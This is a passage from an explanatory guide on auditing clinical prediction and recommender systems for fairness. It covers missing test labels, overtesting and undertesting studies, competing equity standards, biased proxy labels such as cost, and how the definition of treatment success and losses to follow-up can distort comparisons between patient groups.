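| Blood culture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The gap for blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points before matching, so differences in age, complaint and triage score accounted for most of it. Black patients had more troponin tests than their white matches. University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* (2024), a press release about the study, gives testing rates "up to 4.5% higher" for white patients. That is larger than any difference in the paper's main matched analysis, and the release omits the troponin result.

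An auditor should therefore check which test defines the label. A sepsis model whose label requires a blood culture might underestimate risk in Black patients at these hospitals, but that reasoning would not apply to a label based on troponin. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in testing do not show which group got the right amount. The triage score is also a recorded decision and may be biased, though the results were similar when they matched patients without it.

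In a much larger study, *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) looked for tests that found nothing. They analysed 3,683,055 hospital encounters in four US states, all of which ended with a diagnosis that only named a symptom: nausea or vomiting, abdominal pain, chest pain or fainting. Coding rules allow such a diagnosis only when clinicians have found nothing more specific. If a patient had an abdominal CT scan and left with a diagnosis of "abdominal pain", the scan presumably didn't explain the pain.

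Among patients sent home from the emergency department, Black patients had 26% lower odds of such a test than white patients at the same hospital, after adjustment for insurance and neighbourhood income (odds ratio 0.74). If 34% of white patients were tested, about 28% of Black patients would be. The difference was much smaller among patients kept under observation (odds ratio 0.92) and absent among those admitted (1.00).

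This difference might mean that white patients had more useless scans, or that Black patients went home with undiagnosed illnesses. Ellenbogen and colleagues suspect both, but they had no data on missed diagnoses. The study design also excludes every patient whose test found something, so part of the difference could arise because tests found something more often in Black patients. They partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with patients' reason for coming in instead of the final diagnosis, and the difference among patients sent home was similar.

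### Following the patients nobody tested

To tell overtesting from undertesting, an auditor needs to know what happened to patients afterwards. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examined both problems in testing for heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Clinicians tested for a blockage in 2.9% of these visits, with either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries to see where they are blocked. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then got a stent or open-heart surgery, and the paper used this share as the diagnostic yield.

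They trained a model on 16,405 characteristics to predict which tests would lead to treatment. They used it only to sort new patients by predicted risk, and then looked at what happened to the patients in each risk band, rather than assuming the model was right when it disagreed with the physicians.

A low yield among tested patients indicates overtesting. The yield was 1% in the lowest tenth of predicted risk and 55% in the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used trial evidence on how much treatment helps to convert these yields into a cost per year of life saved. The average was $89,714, below the common limit of $150,000 for good value. But 62% of the tests exceeded that limit, and the cost in the lowest-risk fifth was $1.35 million.

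Undertesting is harder to show because untested patients have no test results. Physicians tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest risk band, but they may have had good reasons not to test the rest, since they could see the patient and the electrocardiogram (ECG), and the model was given no information from either. If the model's predictions were correct, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 more positive results, in a sample where physicians had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered that implausible. When they added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients.

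They therefore counted adverse events in the 30 days after the visit: a late diagnosis of a blockage or heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events exceeds 2%. Among all untested patients the rate was 1.1%, but it was 15.6% in the highest risk band and 8.3% in the top two bands together, so the patients in these bands were in fact at high risk.

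Physicians might still have recognised the danger but decided that the patient was too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis. They then looked at patients who had not even had an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and routine whenever anyone suspects a heart problem. Among those the model placed in the highest of four risk bands, 4.3% had an adverse event.

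#### What shift changes add

Comparing tested patients with untested ones can't show whether testing affects survival, because whatever the physician noticed may have affected both the decision to test and the patient's survival. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead compared shifts. Some triage teams send more patients towards testing than others, and patients don't choose when to arrive based on who is on duty. If arrival is as good as random after accounting for the hour and day, shifts that test more and shifts that test less should receive equally frail patients with equally worrying ECGs. Physicians may know much more than the data show, but that hidden information should be about the same on both kinds of shift. A difference in survival would then come from the testing and the treatment that followed.

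On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts fared no better. But among high-risk patients, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. Extra tests should not have helped this group if physicians had been leaving untested only the high-risk patients who would not benefit.

The argument holds only if patients are comparable across shifts, and they were comparable in age, sex, race, income and heart risk factors. It also assumes that the triage team affects survival only through testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that a generally better team would have helped low-risk patients too. That is sensible, but it doesn't rule out a team that is better at spotting heart patients and also gets them blood thinners or closer monitoring.

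The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one example, a highest-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If three percentage points were the typical difference, almost every additional test would have had to prevent a death to account for the effect. The paper's statistical model of the shifts gives a much wider range, from 5.8% to 32.3%, which would mean about one death prevented for every ten additional tests. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its magnitude. The result also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested.

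National Medicare data supported the finding of both errors, with 52.6% of tests classed as overtesting. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could not repeat the shift analysis on the Medicare data because it lacked arrival times.

#### Using the method in a fairness audit

Mullainathan and Obermeyer wrote mainly about efficiency, but an auditor can repeat their comparisons within each patient group. Their appendix gives a first indication that physicians tested Hispanic patients too little, and older patients and women slightly too much, relative to predicted risk.

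The result for women depends heavily on the label, because the model predicts stents and surgery, which treat blockages in the large coronary arteries. Petersen and colleagues mention a disease of the small heart vessels that clinicians underdiagnose and researchers believe affects mainly women. A woman with that disease may have good reason to be tested, but her test may still count as wasted.

Adverse events can also be recorded unequally. Data on deaths came from national records, but the hospital recorded other events only if the patient returned to the same health system. If people in one group more often go elsewhere or stay at home, undertesting in that group will look less serious than it is.

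### Equal yield can hide unequal treatment

Comparing average yields, the share of tests that find disease, is not a safe way to tell whether clinicians apply the same standard to both groups. Tests can find disease more often in group 1 than in group 0 even when clinicians do not demand a higher risk before testing group 1, and yields can be equal even when the standards differ. An invented example shows how.

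| Risk of disease | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 patients, all tested | 100 patients, none tested |
| 30% | no patients | 100 patients, all tested |
| 50% | 100 patients, all tested | no patients |
| Cases found per test | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Tests have the same yield in both groups, but clinicians test people with a 10% risk in group 0 and not in group 1. The average yield doesn't reveal this difference because it combines patients who are only just risky enough to be tested with patients at a 50% risk, whom clinicians would have tested under almost any standard. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. It can also make equal treatment look unequal, because clinicians who apply one threshold to everyone will have a higher yield in a group that contains more very sick people.

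An auditor can get closer to the margin by comparing testing rates and yields within narrow bands of predicted risk, much as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did for the whole hospital. Chang and colleagues suggest threshold tests, statistical models that estimate the risk at which clinicians start to test each group. These models use the testing rate as well as the yield (in the example, clinicians tested everyone in group 0 but only half of group 1). They depend on assumptions about how risk is spread within each group, so the auditor should check whether the answer changes under other plausible assumptions. The auditor can also use variation between shifts, because the extra patients tested on high-testing shifts are mostly near the margin, but few hospitals will have enough of these patients in a small group for a precise comparison.

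### Corrections for missing test results

The simplest correction is to train and audit on tested patients alone. This can work if the data contain everything relevant to the disease that clinicians considered, because tested and untested patients with the same recorded characteristics then have the same risk. Otherwise it can fail badly, as Schubert and colleagues found. They trained three models on the ECGs of catheterised patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. The models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among other catheterised patients. For patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a proxy for missed disease, and the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

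Their explanation is that some heart disease doesn't appear on an ECG. Physicians catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as her symptoms or a blood test, and these patients often have a blockage. A normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease within the catheterised group, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of higher risk, even though it indicates lower risk for everyone else.

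Part of the drop could reflect the change of outcome, since many cardiac events are unrelated to a missed blockage. But Schubert and colleagues also trained models on different types of heart attack and tested them all on the same untested patients. Models for types that tend to show on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. This supports their advice to choose a label that the model's inputs can reveal and to evaluate the model on untested patients. In their simulation, weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested did not prevent the reversal when the weights used only the model's inputs. Weighting helped when it also used the information hidden from the model, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

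#### Filling in the missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, keep the untested patients but stop treating them as healthy. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on tested patients to estimate the probability of disease, *f*(*X*).
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's probability of being tested, from both *X* and *A*.
3. Keep the test result as the label for tested patients. Give each untested patient the estimate *f*(*X*) as a provisional label, or pseudo-label.
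4. Retrain the disease model on all patients, with a penalty that lowers the estimates for untested patients, more strongly where testing was likely. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

Ordinary training tends to overrate patients from well-tested groups relative to those from undertested ones, and the penalty counteracts this. For patients who had no chance of being tested, the penalty has no effect and the method learns nothing, because no comparable patient has a result.

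In one simulation, clinicians were twice as likely to test patients from the group in which the disease was half as common. The new method reached a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as negative. A model trained only on tested patients did slightly better on average (0.815), but its worst-case AUC was much lower (0.623, against 0.768 for the new method).

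Chang and Wiens also used the records of 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. Because so few results were missing, they could treat the recorded sepsis labels as true, hide some of them and measure how well the method performed without them. Its AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels, but neither is high enough for much clinical use. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller differences between Black and white patients, although one of those was useless as a predictor. The method also assumes that *X* contains every cause of the disease and that group membership does not affect the disease directly. Hidden information like that which caused errors in the ECG models would violate the first assumption.

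An auditor can also fill in missing labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes computing the disparity between groups from true labels where they exist and predicted labels elsewhere. The tenfold excess of predicted heart blockages suggests that such predictions can distort an audit. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) builds on doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of who has a recorded outcome, so the estimate can still be sound if one model is wrong. For patients whose treatment made the true outcome unobservable, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies on clinicians' judgments of what would have happened otherwise.

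#### Reporting a range

The auditor can report the range of predictive values consistent with the data instead of guessing the missing results. In the first example of this section, the model flagged 80 patients in group 1, of whom 40 tested positive and 40 had no test. The predictive value would be 50% if all the untested patients were healthy and 100% if all were sick. For group 0, the range is 80% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the records do not establish that the model is worse for group 1.

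Such ranges reflect the real uncertainty but are often too wide to be useful. Assumptions about how clinicians selected patients can narrow them. For example, an audit might assume a limit on how much sicker tested patients are than untested patients with the same recorded data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) credits Rambachan and colleagues (2025) with a general framework for such bounds, and develops statistical inference for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when outcomes are observed only for selected cases.

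Testing more patients would narrow the range without any such assumption. If a test is cheap and safe, the hospital could offer it to a random sample of untested patients who had been flagged. In the example, all of them would test positive and the apparent gap between the groups would disappear. Catheterisation can cause a stroke or kidney failure, so a hospital could not reasonably offer it at random, and an auditor of heart attack care will usually have to rely on adverse events and natural experiments.

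## Deciding what should be equal between groups

An auditor who had a correct test result for every patient would still have to decide which quantity should be equal between groups. Equal testing at equal risk is one option, but other reasonable standards can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same system.

### Five candidates

An auditor could ask for groups to end up equally healthy, which health economists call outcome egalitarianism. People need health for almost everything they do, so gaps in health between groups matter whatever their cause. But a system that recommends wrist X-rays affects only a small part of anyone's health, and few people would blame it for 80-year-olds being frailer than 20-year-olds.

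Under gain egalitarianism, both groups should instead benefit by the same amount, and checking this requires some measure of treatment success. The benefit is closer to what a recommender can influence because it excludes differences that existed before the patients arrived, but equalizing it leaves those differences in place.

The standard most familiar to clinicians is probably equal care for equal need, under which patients who need a scan equally should be equally likely to get one. Groups with different needs may then receive different amounts of care. To apply this standard, the auditor has to define need. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* describes a common approach that defines need as severity of illness and treats capacity to benefit as a matter of efficiency. A patient with an untreatable cancer has great need by that definition, but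 little if need means the expected benefit from treatment.

Equal access means that patients have the same opportunity to have an examination, whether or not they use it. One of the three Dutch views on priority setting in *Who should receive treatment?* (Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer, 2018) is labelled "Equal right to healthcare". An equal access standard respects a patient's decision to decline a scan. However, the same appointment may be much harder to keep for someone who would lose a day's pay than for a retired person.

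The auditor could also examine the procedure instead of the results. *Procedural justice in public health care resource allocation* (2005) takes six features of a fair procedure from legal studies: accuracy, consistency, impartiality, reversibility, transparency and voice (the people affected get a hearing).

### Why equal gains and equal final health conflict

Suppose two equally large groups of patients have weak hands after a fracture. On a 100-point scale of hand function, group 0 starts at an average of 40 and group 1 at 60. For every pair of patients, one from each group, the clinic has enough physiotherapy to add 20 points between them.

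| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| After equal gains (10 points each) | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| After all 20 points go to group 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If the groups start at *h*₀ and *h*₁ and gain *g*₀ and *g*₁, then

final gap = (*h*₁ − *h*₀) + (*g*₁ − *g*₀)

If both groups gain equally, the second bracket is zero and the whole starting gap remains. To close the gap, group 0 must gain more than group 1 by exactly the amount it started behind. Both standards can therefore be met at once only if the groups start level.

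Tsuchiya and Dolan (2009) suggest in *Equality of what in health?* that the same person might favour either standard, depending on what is at stake. In a commune close to starvation, fairness may mean that everyone gets enough to survive, even if that takes unequal rations, while in a rich commune it may mean equal rations.

### What people in Sheffield preferred

To find out which standard people apply to health, Tsuchiya and Dolan wrote to 2,000 people on the electoral register in two parts of Sheffield. They selected 192 of the 257 who agreed to take part, aiming for a representative mix of ages and sexes. Of these, 128 came to a group session and 123 gave usable answers. (The counts for the two versions of the questionnaire, 54 and 67, add up to only 121.)

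One question described two equally large groups with life expectancies of 73 and 78 years. Participants ranked six programmes, with no ties allowed.

| Years gained, worse-off group | Years gained, better-off group | Resulting life expectancies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75 and 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 76 and 79 |
| 4 | 0 | 77 and 78 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 76.5 and 78 |
| 3 | 0 | 76 and 78 |
| 2 | 0 | 75 and 78 |

The top three programmes each add four years in total and differ only in how they divide those years. Someone who wants equal final health will prefer 4 and 0 to 3 and 1, and 3 and 1 to 2 and 2. Someone who wants equal gains will rank them in the reverse order. The last three show how much total gain a person would give up for a smaller gap.

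One version of the questionnaire compared the lowest and highest social classes, and the other compared men and women, with men worse off. A similar question concerned long-term illness, which affected 40% of the worse-off group and 12% of the better-off group. For that question, women were the worse-off sex.

| Ranking in line with | Social class | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Equal final health (life expectancy) | 44% | 33% |
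| Equal gains (life expectancy) | 9% | 35% |
| Equal final health (long-term illness) | 52% | 39% |
| Equal gains (long-term illness) | 24% | 32% |

The remaining participants preferred the middle programme or gave a ranking that fitted neither standard. Participants evidently judged the same five-year gap differently depending on who was behind. Some disliked the gap enough to withhold a benefit from the better-off group. Among 61 people whose rankings allowed the comparison, 21% preferred two extra years for the worse-off group alone to two extra years for both. Similarly, an auditor who looks only at the size of a gap would see an improvement if a hospital closed it by treating the better-off group worse.

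Schlör and Hotho cite this study for their claim that most of the public prefers outcome-centred fairness in medicine, but it doesn't support that claim. The questionnaire described every programme by its results and gave no information about how anyone would reach the decision. Tsuchiya and Dolan use "outcome" to mean final health as opposed to gains in health, whereas people who write about algorithms often use it to mean results, including gains, as opposed to procedure.

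Equal final health didn't get a majority either. With both versions combined, 38% ranked the programmes in line with it for life expectancy and 45% for illness. The preference for equal final health between social classes also isn't universal. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* reports that a majority favoured equal health benefits across income groups, although it used a different kind of survey.

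### Surveys about procedure

Other surveys did ask about procedure, some of them before Tsuchiya and Dolan's. Wailoo and Anand (2005), in *The nature of procedural preferences for health-care rationing decisions*, asked the public about six aspects of procedure and sorted respondents into "proceduralists" (47%), "pluralists" (15%) and "anti-consequentialists" (38%). They conclude that consequences matter but are not enough to base public decisions about health care on. In the UK survey on the six features from legal studies, about 80 people ranked accuracy first, followed by consistency and impartiality. Between a quarter and a third valued a given feature purely for its own sake. These surveys show that people value fair procedure, but they don't measure how much equality of results people would give up for it.

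Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Lottery or Triage?*. They asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half the respondents rated whether a lottery was an appropriate way to allocate the doses, and the other half rated a committee of expert physicians, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The average was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee scored higher in every country. A lottery is about as consistent and impartial as a procedure can be, so people seem to want more than consistency and impartiality. But a committee is also a procedure, and respondents may have trusted the physicians to be fair as well as to choose the right nurses.

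People may also call a procedure fair and still not want to use it. Thomas and colleagues describe experiments in which 36% of Dutch students thought a coin flip was a fair way to allocate treatment, but only 17% chose to flip one. Others combine procedure with a judgement about who deserves more. In *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, 301 respondents considered random allocation between two patients of different ages. Of these, 17% favoured equal chances, 63% gave priority to the younger patient and 20% favoured the older one.

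None of these surveys asked people to choose between a fair procedure with unequal results and a less fair one with more equal results, which is the choice that Schlör and Hotho's claim requires. The answers might not be stable either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites studies of kidney allocation that found substantial diversity and instability in individual responses. Even a large, stable majority could favour a rule that is unfair to a minority. Surveys can tell a hospital which standards its patients are likely to accept, but the hospital still has to choose one and defend it.

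### Cost in place of need

Once the hospital has chosen a standard, the auditor needs a recorded quantity that measures it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) investigated the best-known example of a wrong choice, a US algorithm that used costs as a proxy for need. Health systems used the algorithm to find patients for a programme that offers extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. It predicted each patient's costs for the year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment and asked doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

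The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so even a perfect prediction of costs would have understated how ill they were.

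The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. They measured illness by the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict.

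To see what a different label could achieve, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data, again without using race, and tested them on the rest.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up that year | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share remained far below 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The combined label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

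The number of chronic conditions a patient has is a much better proxy for need than cost, but it has weaknesses. A condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, so if Black patients are undertested, this label would also make them look healthier than they are. The count also measures severity more closely than expected benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most from the programme.

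*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem in four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Readmission measures use of care, which also depends on insurance, willingness to seek help and local hospitals' resources. The first question in the paper's checklist is therefore whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

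### Differences an audit should accept

Groups with different needs should get different examinations, as Schlör and Hotho point out for children and elderly people. Older people break their hips more often and so need more hip X-rays. A CT scan carries a higher lifetime risk of cancer for a child than for an 80-year-old, which is a good reason to try ultrasound first for children when it is adequate for the diagnosis.

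In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) give a useful way to tell when patients' interests conflict. They call a prediction "polar" if one end of the scale is always better for the patient, as when a high score gets someone a scarce donor organ. If the doctor and patient both want the option that suits the patient best, the prediction is "non-polar", and Paulus and Kent consider fairness concerns not germane. The choice between ultrasound and CT for a child is non-polar, but deciding who gets the only free MRI appointment is polar. Inaccurate recommendations can harm a group in either case. Paulus and Kent treat this harm separately, as algorithmic bias, but a fairness auditor should look for both algorithmic bias and unfairness in polar decisions.

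Deciding which factors can justify a difference is harder. Suppose an auditor compares scan rates only among patients with the same number of earlier specialist visits. If one group had trouble getting those visits, adjusting for them will hide part of the inequality she is looking for. Paulus and Kent warn that choosing which factors to adjust for raises complex fairness concerns.

The auditor should therefore write down which differences she will accept before she sees the results, since it is easy to think of a medical explanation for almost any gap afterwards. Each entry needs a reason and a finding that would count against it. These examples are invented:

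| Difference | Proposed reason | What would count against it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children get fewer CT scans than adults after similar head injuries | Higher lifetime risk from radiation | More missed injuries among children | Accept |
| Women with chest pain get fewer troponin tests than men | Fewer heart attacks among women | Fewer tests for women at the same level of risk | Undecided until the auditor has compared patients at equal risk |
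| Uninsured patients get fewer scans than insured patients with the same symptoms | No medical reason | Not applicable | Do not accept |

The entries should be specific, because a good reason for giving children fewer hip X-rays doesn't justify giving them fewer wrist X-rays. Clinicians from the relevant specialty should check the medical claims and set a date to review them. Some entries will involve value judgements. The participants in Sheffield were more willing to leave a gap in life expectancy between men and women than between social classes, and medical evidence alone can't show whether they were right. For these entries, the hospital should record who made the judgement and consult patients from the groups concerned.

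### Auditing the procedure when there is no usable outcome

At the hospital that Schlör and Hotho describe, many examination records are not linked even to the original request, so an auditor may be unable to define an outcome. She can still inspect the procedure by checking whether the system has equally complete information about both groups, whether the hospital uses the same threshold for everyone, and whether staff can overrule a recommendation. She can also change only the patient's group in a test case and see whether the recommendation changes.

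Auditors have reason to examine how decisions are made even when outcomes are available. Paulus and Kent argue that fair decisions can also produce unequal results, so a gap between groups does not prove that anyone treated patients unfairly. They also describe two competing aims in anti-discrimination law, protecting individuals from biased decisions (anticlassification) and removing inequality between groups (antisubordination). Equal results do little to guarantee that individual decisions are unbiased, and a fair process is unlikely to satisfy people who want to remove inequality between groups.

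Software can document much of the procedure automatically. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, propose a log that records where the data came from, which model version was in use and how it reached each decision. They tested the log on 1,000 artificial patient records, generated so that men were less likely to be readmitted than equally sick women. One of their two models showed a statistically significant difference in sensitivity between the sexes (0.256, p = 0.008), and the other did not (0.055, p = 0.57). The log may help an auditor trace the cause of such a difference, but she still needs an outcome label to calculate sensitivity.

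A consistent procedure can also harm one group, as the cost algorithm did. It ignored race, used the same formula and threshold for everyone, and predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor who checked only consistency and impartiality would have approved it. Checking its accuracy would have revealed the harm only if she had compared the scores with patients' health rather than their costs. An audit of procedure can uncover faults, such as a higher threshold for one group. If it finds none, the auditor should report only that the procedure was consistent and leave open whether both groups got the care they needed.

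## Defining and measuring treatment success

An auditor has to know how patients fared after treatment to tell whether both groups got the care they needed. If the system recommends examinations, this outcome is several steps away from the recommendation, because an X-ray improves a patient's health only through the treatment it leads to.

### From examination to health

An examination helps only if it tells the clinician something new, the clinician changes the treatment as a result, and the new treatment works better than the old one would have. Leaving aside any harm from the examination itself, the average benefit per examined patient is roughly

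P(informative result) × P(treatment changes | informative result) × average gain from the change

A normal result can also be informative, for example if it spares someone an unnecessary cast.

Suppose that one in five CT scans of sore wrists reveals a crack that the X-ray missed. Half of these findings lead to a cast instead of a bandage, and the cast improves hand function by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average gain is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or 1 point per scan. Hand function varies far more than that with patients' age, work and physiotherapy. If the standard deviation is 20 points, even a randomised trial would need about 6,400 patients with a scan and 6,400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor comparing small patient groups at one hospital would have far too few patients to use this method.

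A step in the chain can also fail for only one group. If patients in group 1 get the same scans but can't get an appointment with a hand surgeon, they will recover less well for reasons unrelated to the recommender. The auditor should therefore record how often the examination found something, how often treatment changed, and how patients fared. Effects are easier to detect at the earlier steps, but those steps depend more on clinicians' decisions. For example, Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured diagnostic yield by counting heart tests that were followed by a stent or surgery, which shows that a cardiologist acted on the result but not that the patient benefited.

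### What a definition has to settle

Two auditors can get different answers from the same wrist injury records if they define recovery differently. The table gives one invented definition and shows how each choice in it could distort a comparison between groups.

| Choice | Definition for wrist injuries | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Grip strength recovers | People with desk jobs may recover their grip but still be unable to type without pain |
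| Starting point | Day of the X-ray | People who came in late have already partly healed |
| Time window | Three months | Older people may heal as well but more slowly |
| Threshold | 80% of the strength of the other hand | People with arthritis in the other hand pass more easily |
| Source of data | Measurement at a follow-up visit | People who cannot take time off work don't attend |
| Lost patients | Left out | The remaining patients may be unusually healthy or unusually ill |

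The auditor should write down the definition, like the list of acceptable differences, before she compares the groups. The comparison can still be unfair even if the definition is clear. *Outcome observability in evidence on proton pump inhibitor-associated clostridioides difficile outcomes* (2026), which examines research on acid-reducing drugs and a gut infection, notes that a result can be vulnerable to confounding or selection bias even when its starting point, risk period and outcome are specified.

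### A success rule for diabetes

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *A Decision Fusion Framework for Treatment Recommendation Systems*, give a definition that software can apply automatically. They had records of 3,150 encounters with type 2 diabetes patients at a large Chinese hospital and its community centres. Their measure was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. They divided it into four ranges:

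- normal: 6.4 or below
- well controlled: 6.5 to below 7
- moderately controlled: 7 to below 9
- poorly controlled: 9 or above

A prescription counts as successful if the patient's next HbA1c result is in a lower range than the current one, or if the patient stays in the well-controlled range. By this rule, 2,574 of the prescriptions (82%) were successful. Mei and colleagues used these labels to score how treatment recommenders ranked the prescribed drugs.

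The rule gives some odd results:

| HbA1c before | HbA1c after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 7.1 | Failure |
| 7.1 | 6.9 | Success |
| 6.6 | 6.9 | Success |
| 6.3 | 6.2 | Failure |

The first patient improved far more than the second but remained in the moderately controlled range. The third got slightly worse and still counts as a success. The last had normal blood sugar throughout but counts as a failure, because the published wording makes an exception only for the well-controlled range. Mei and colleagues probably didn't intend that, but an auditor who programmed the rule as written would reproduce it.

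These oddities can create a gap between groups that received equally good care. Suppose each group has 100 patients and treatment lowers every patient's HbA1c by exactly one point.

| HbA1c before and after | Result | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 6.5 | Success | 60 patients | 20 patients |
| 8.5 to 7.5 | Failure | 20 patients | 60 patients |
| 9.5 to 8.5 | Success | 20 patients | 20 patients |
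| Success rate | | 80% | 40% |

Treatment appears to work twice as often in group 0, although every patient benefited equally. If the 60 patients in group 1 who started at 8.5 had started at 9.5 instead, they would have been sicker and the group's success rate would have been 100%.

Comparing average changes in HbA1c would remove the gap in this example, but comparing patients from the two groups who started at similar values is safer. In real data, someone who starts at 6.6 has little room to improve, and an unusually high first reading tends to be followed by a lower one even without treatment. The starting value matters for other measures too. Researchers trained models to predict which surgical patients would have a noticeable improvement in pain, function or general health two years later. In the models that used only information from before surgery, the patient's initial score on the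 same questionnaire was consistently among the most important predictors.

The time window in the diabetes rule is also loose, because the "next" test may come three weeks or nine months after the new prescription. At three weeks, HbA1c still largely reflects blood sugar from before the prescription. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* explains that patients' and clinicians' decisions determine when measurements happen in routine care, and that people see their general practitioner more often when they are ill. If one group has poorer access to care, its members may be retested late or only when they feel unwell. An auditor could accept only results from three to six months after the prescription, and report how many patients in each group had such a result.

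Comparisons between hospitals need further care because, as *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out, even ordinary laboratory results depend on local ordering patterns, measurement and reference values.

### Patients who were lost to follow-up

A patient who never has a second HbA1c test gets no label. In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined how widely clinical tools depend on follow-up by reviewing 690 scores and decision rules from MDCalc, a website many clinicians use. For 177 of them (26%), the main outcome involved follow-up after the first visit. For 53 of these, the developers had to phone patients or see them in person, and for another 17 they combined such contact with searches of records or registries.

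The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule excluded patients they could not reach for follow-up, while those of a modified stroke scale filled in assumed values. Obra and colleagues argue that transport, income, disability and language can determine who completes follow-up. They did not measure whether any of the tools worked less well for one group, so the 26% is the share exposed to this risk, not the share shown to be biased.

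An invented example shows how much the handling of patients lost to follow-up can matter. A hospital treats 100 patients in each group and later reaches 90 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. Of those it reaches, 63 in group 0 and 42 in group 1 have recovered.

| Patients the hospital could not reach | Success rate, group 0 | Success rate, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 70% | 70% |
| Counted as failures | 63% | 42% |
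| Counted as successes | 73% | 82% |

The records are compatible with equal success rates in the groups or with a large gap in either direction. As with missing test results, the auditor should report the range of possible success rates for each group, along with its follow-up rate, and try to contact a random sample of the patients lost to follow-up.

Often the hospital doesn't even know that an outcome is missing. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, gives the example of a patient whose readmission to a different hospital leaves no trace in the first hospital's records. If hospitals never record readmissions that didn't happen, then

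recorded rate = true rate × probability that the hospital records a readmission that occurs

Suppose 20% of patients in each group are readmitted somewhere, and the hospital records 90% of these readmissions in group 0 but only 60% in group 1. The recorded rates are 18% and 12%, so group 1 appears to fare better. If the outcome were a favourable event, such as recovery, the same under-recording would make group 1 appear to fare worse.

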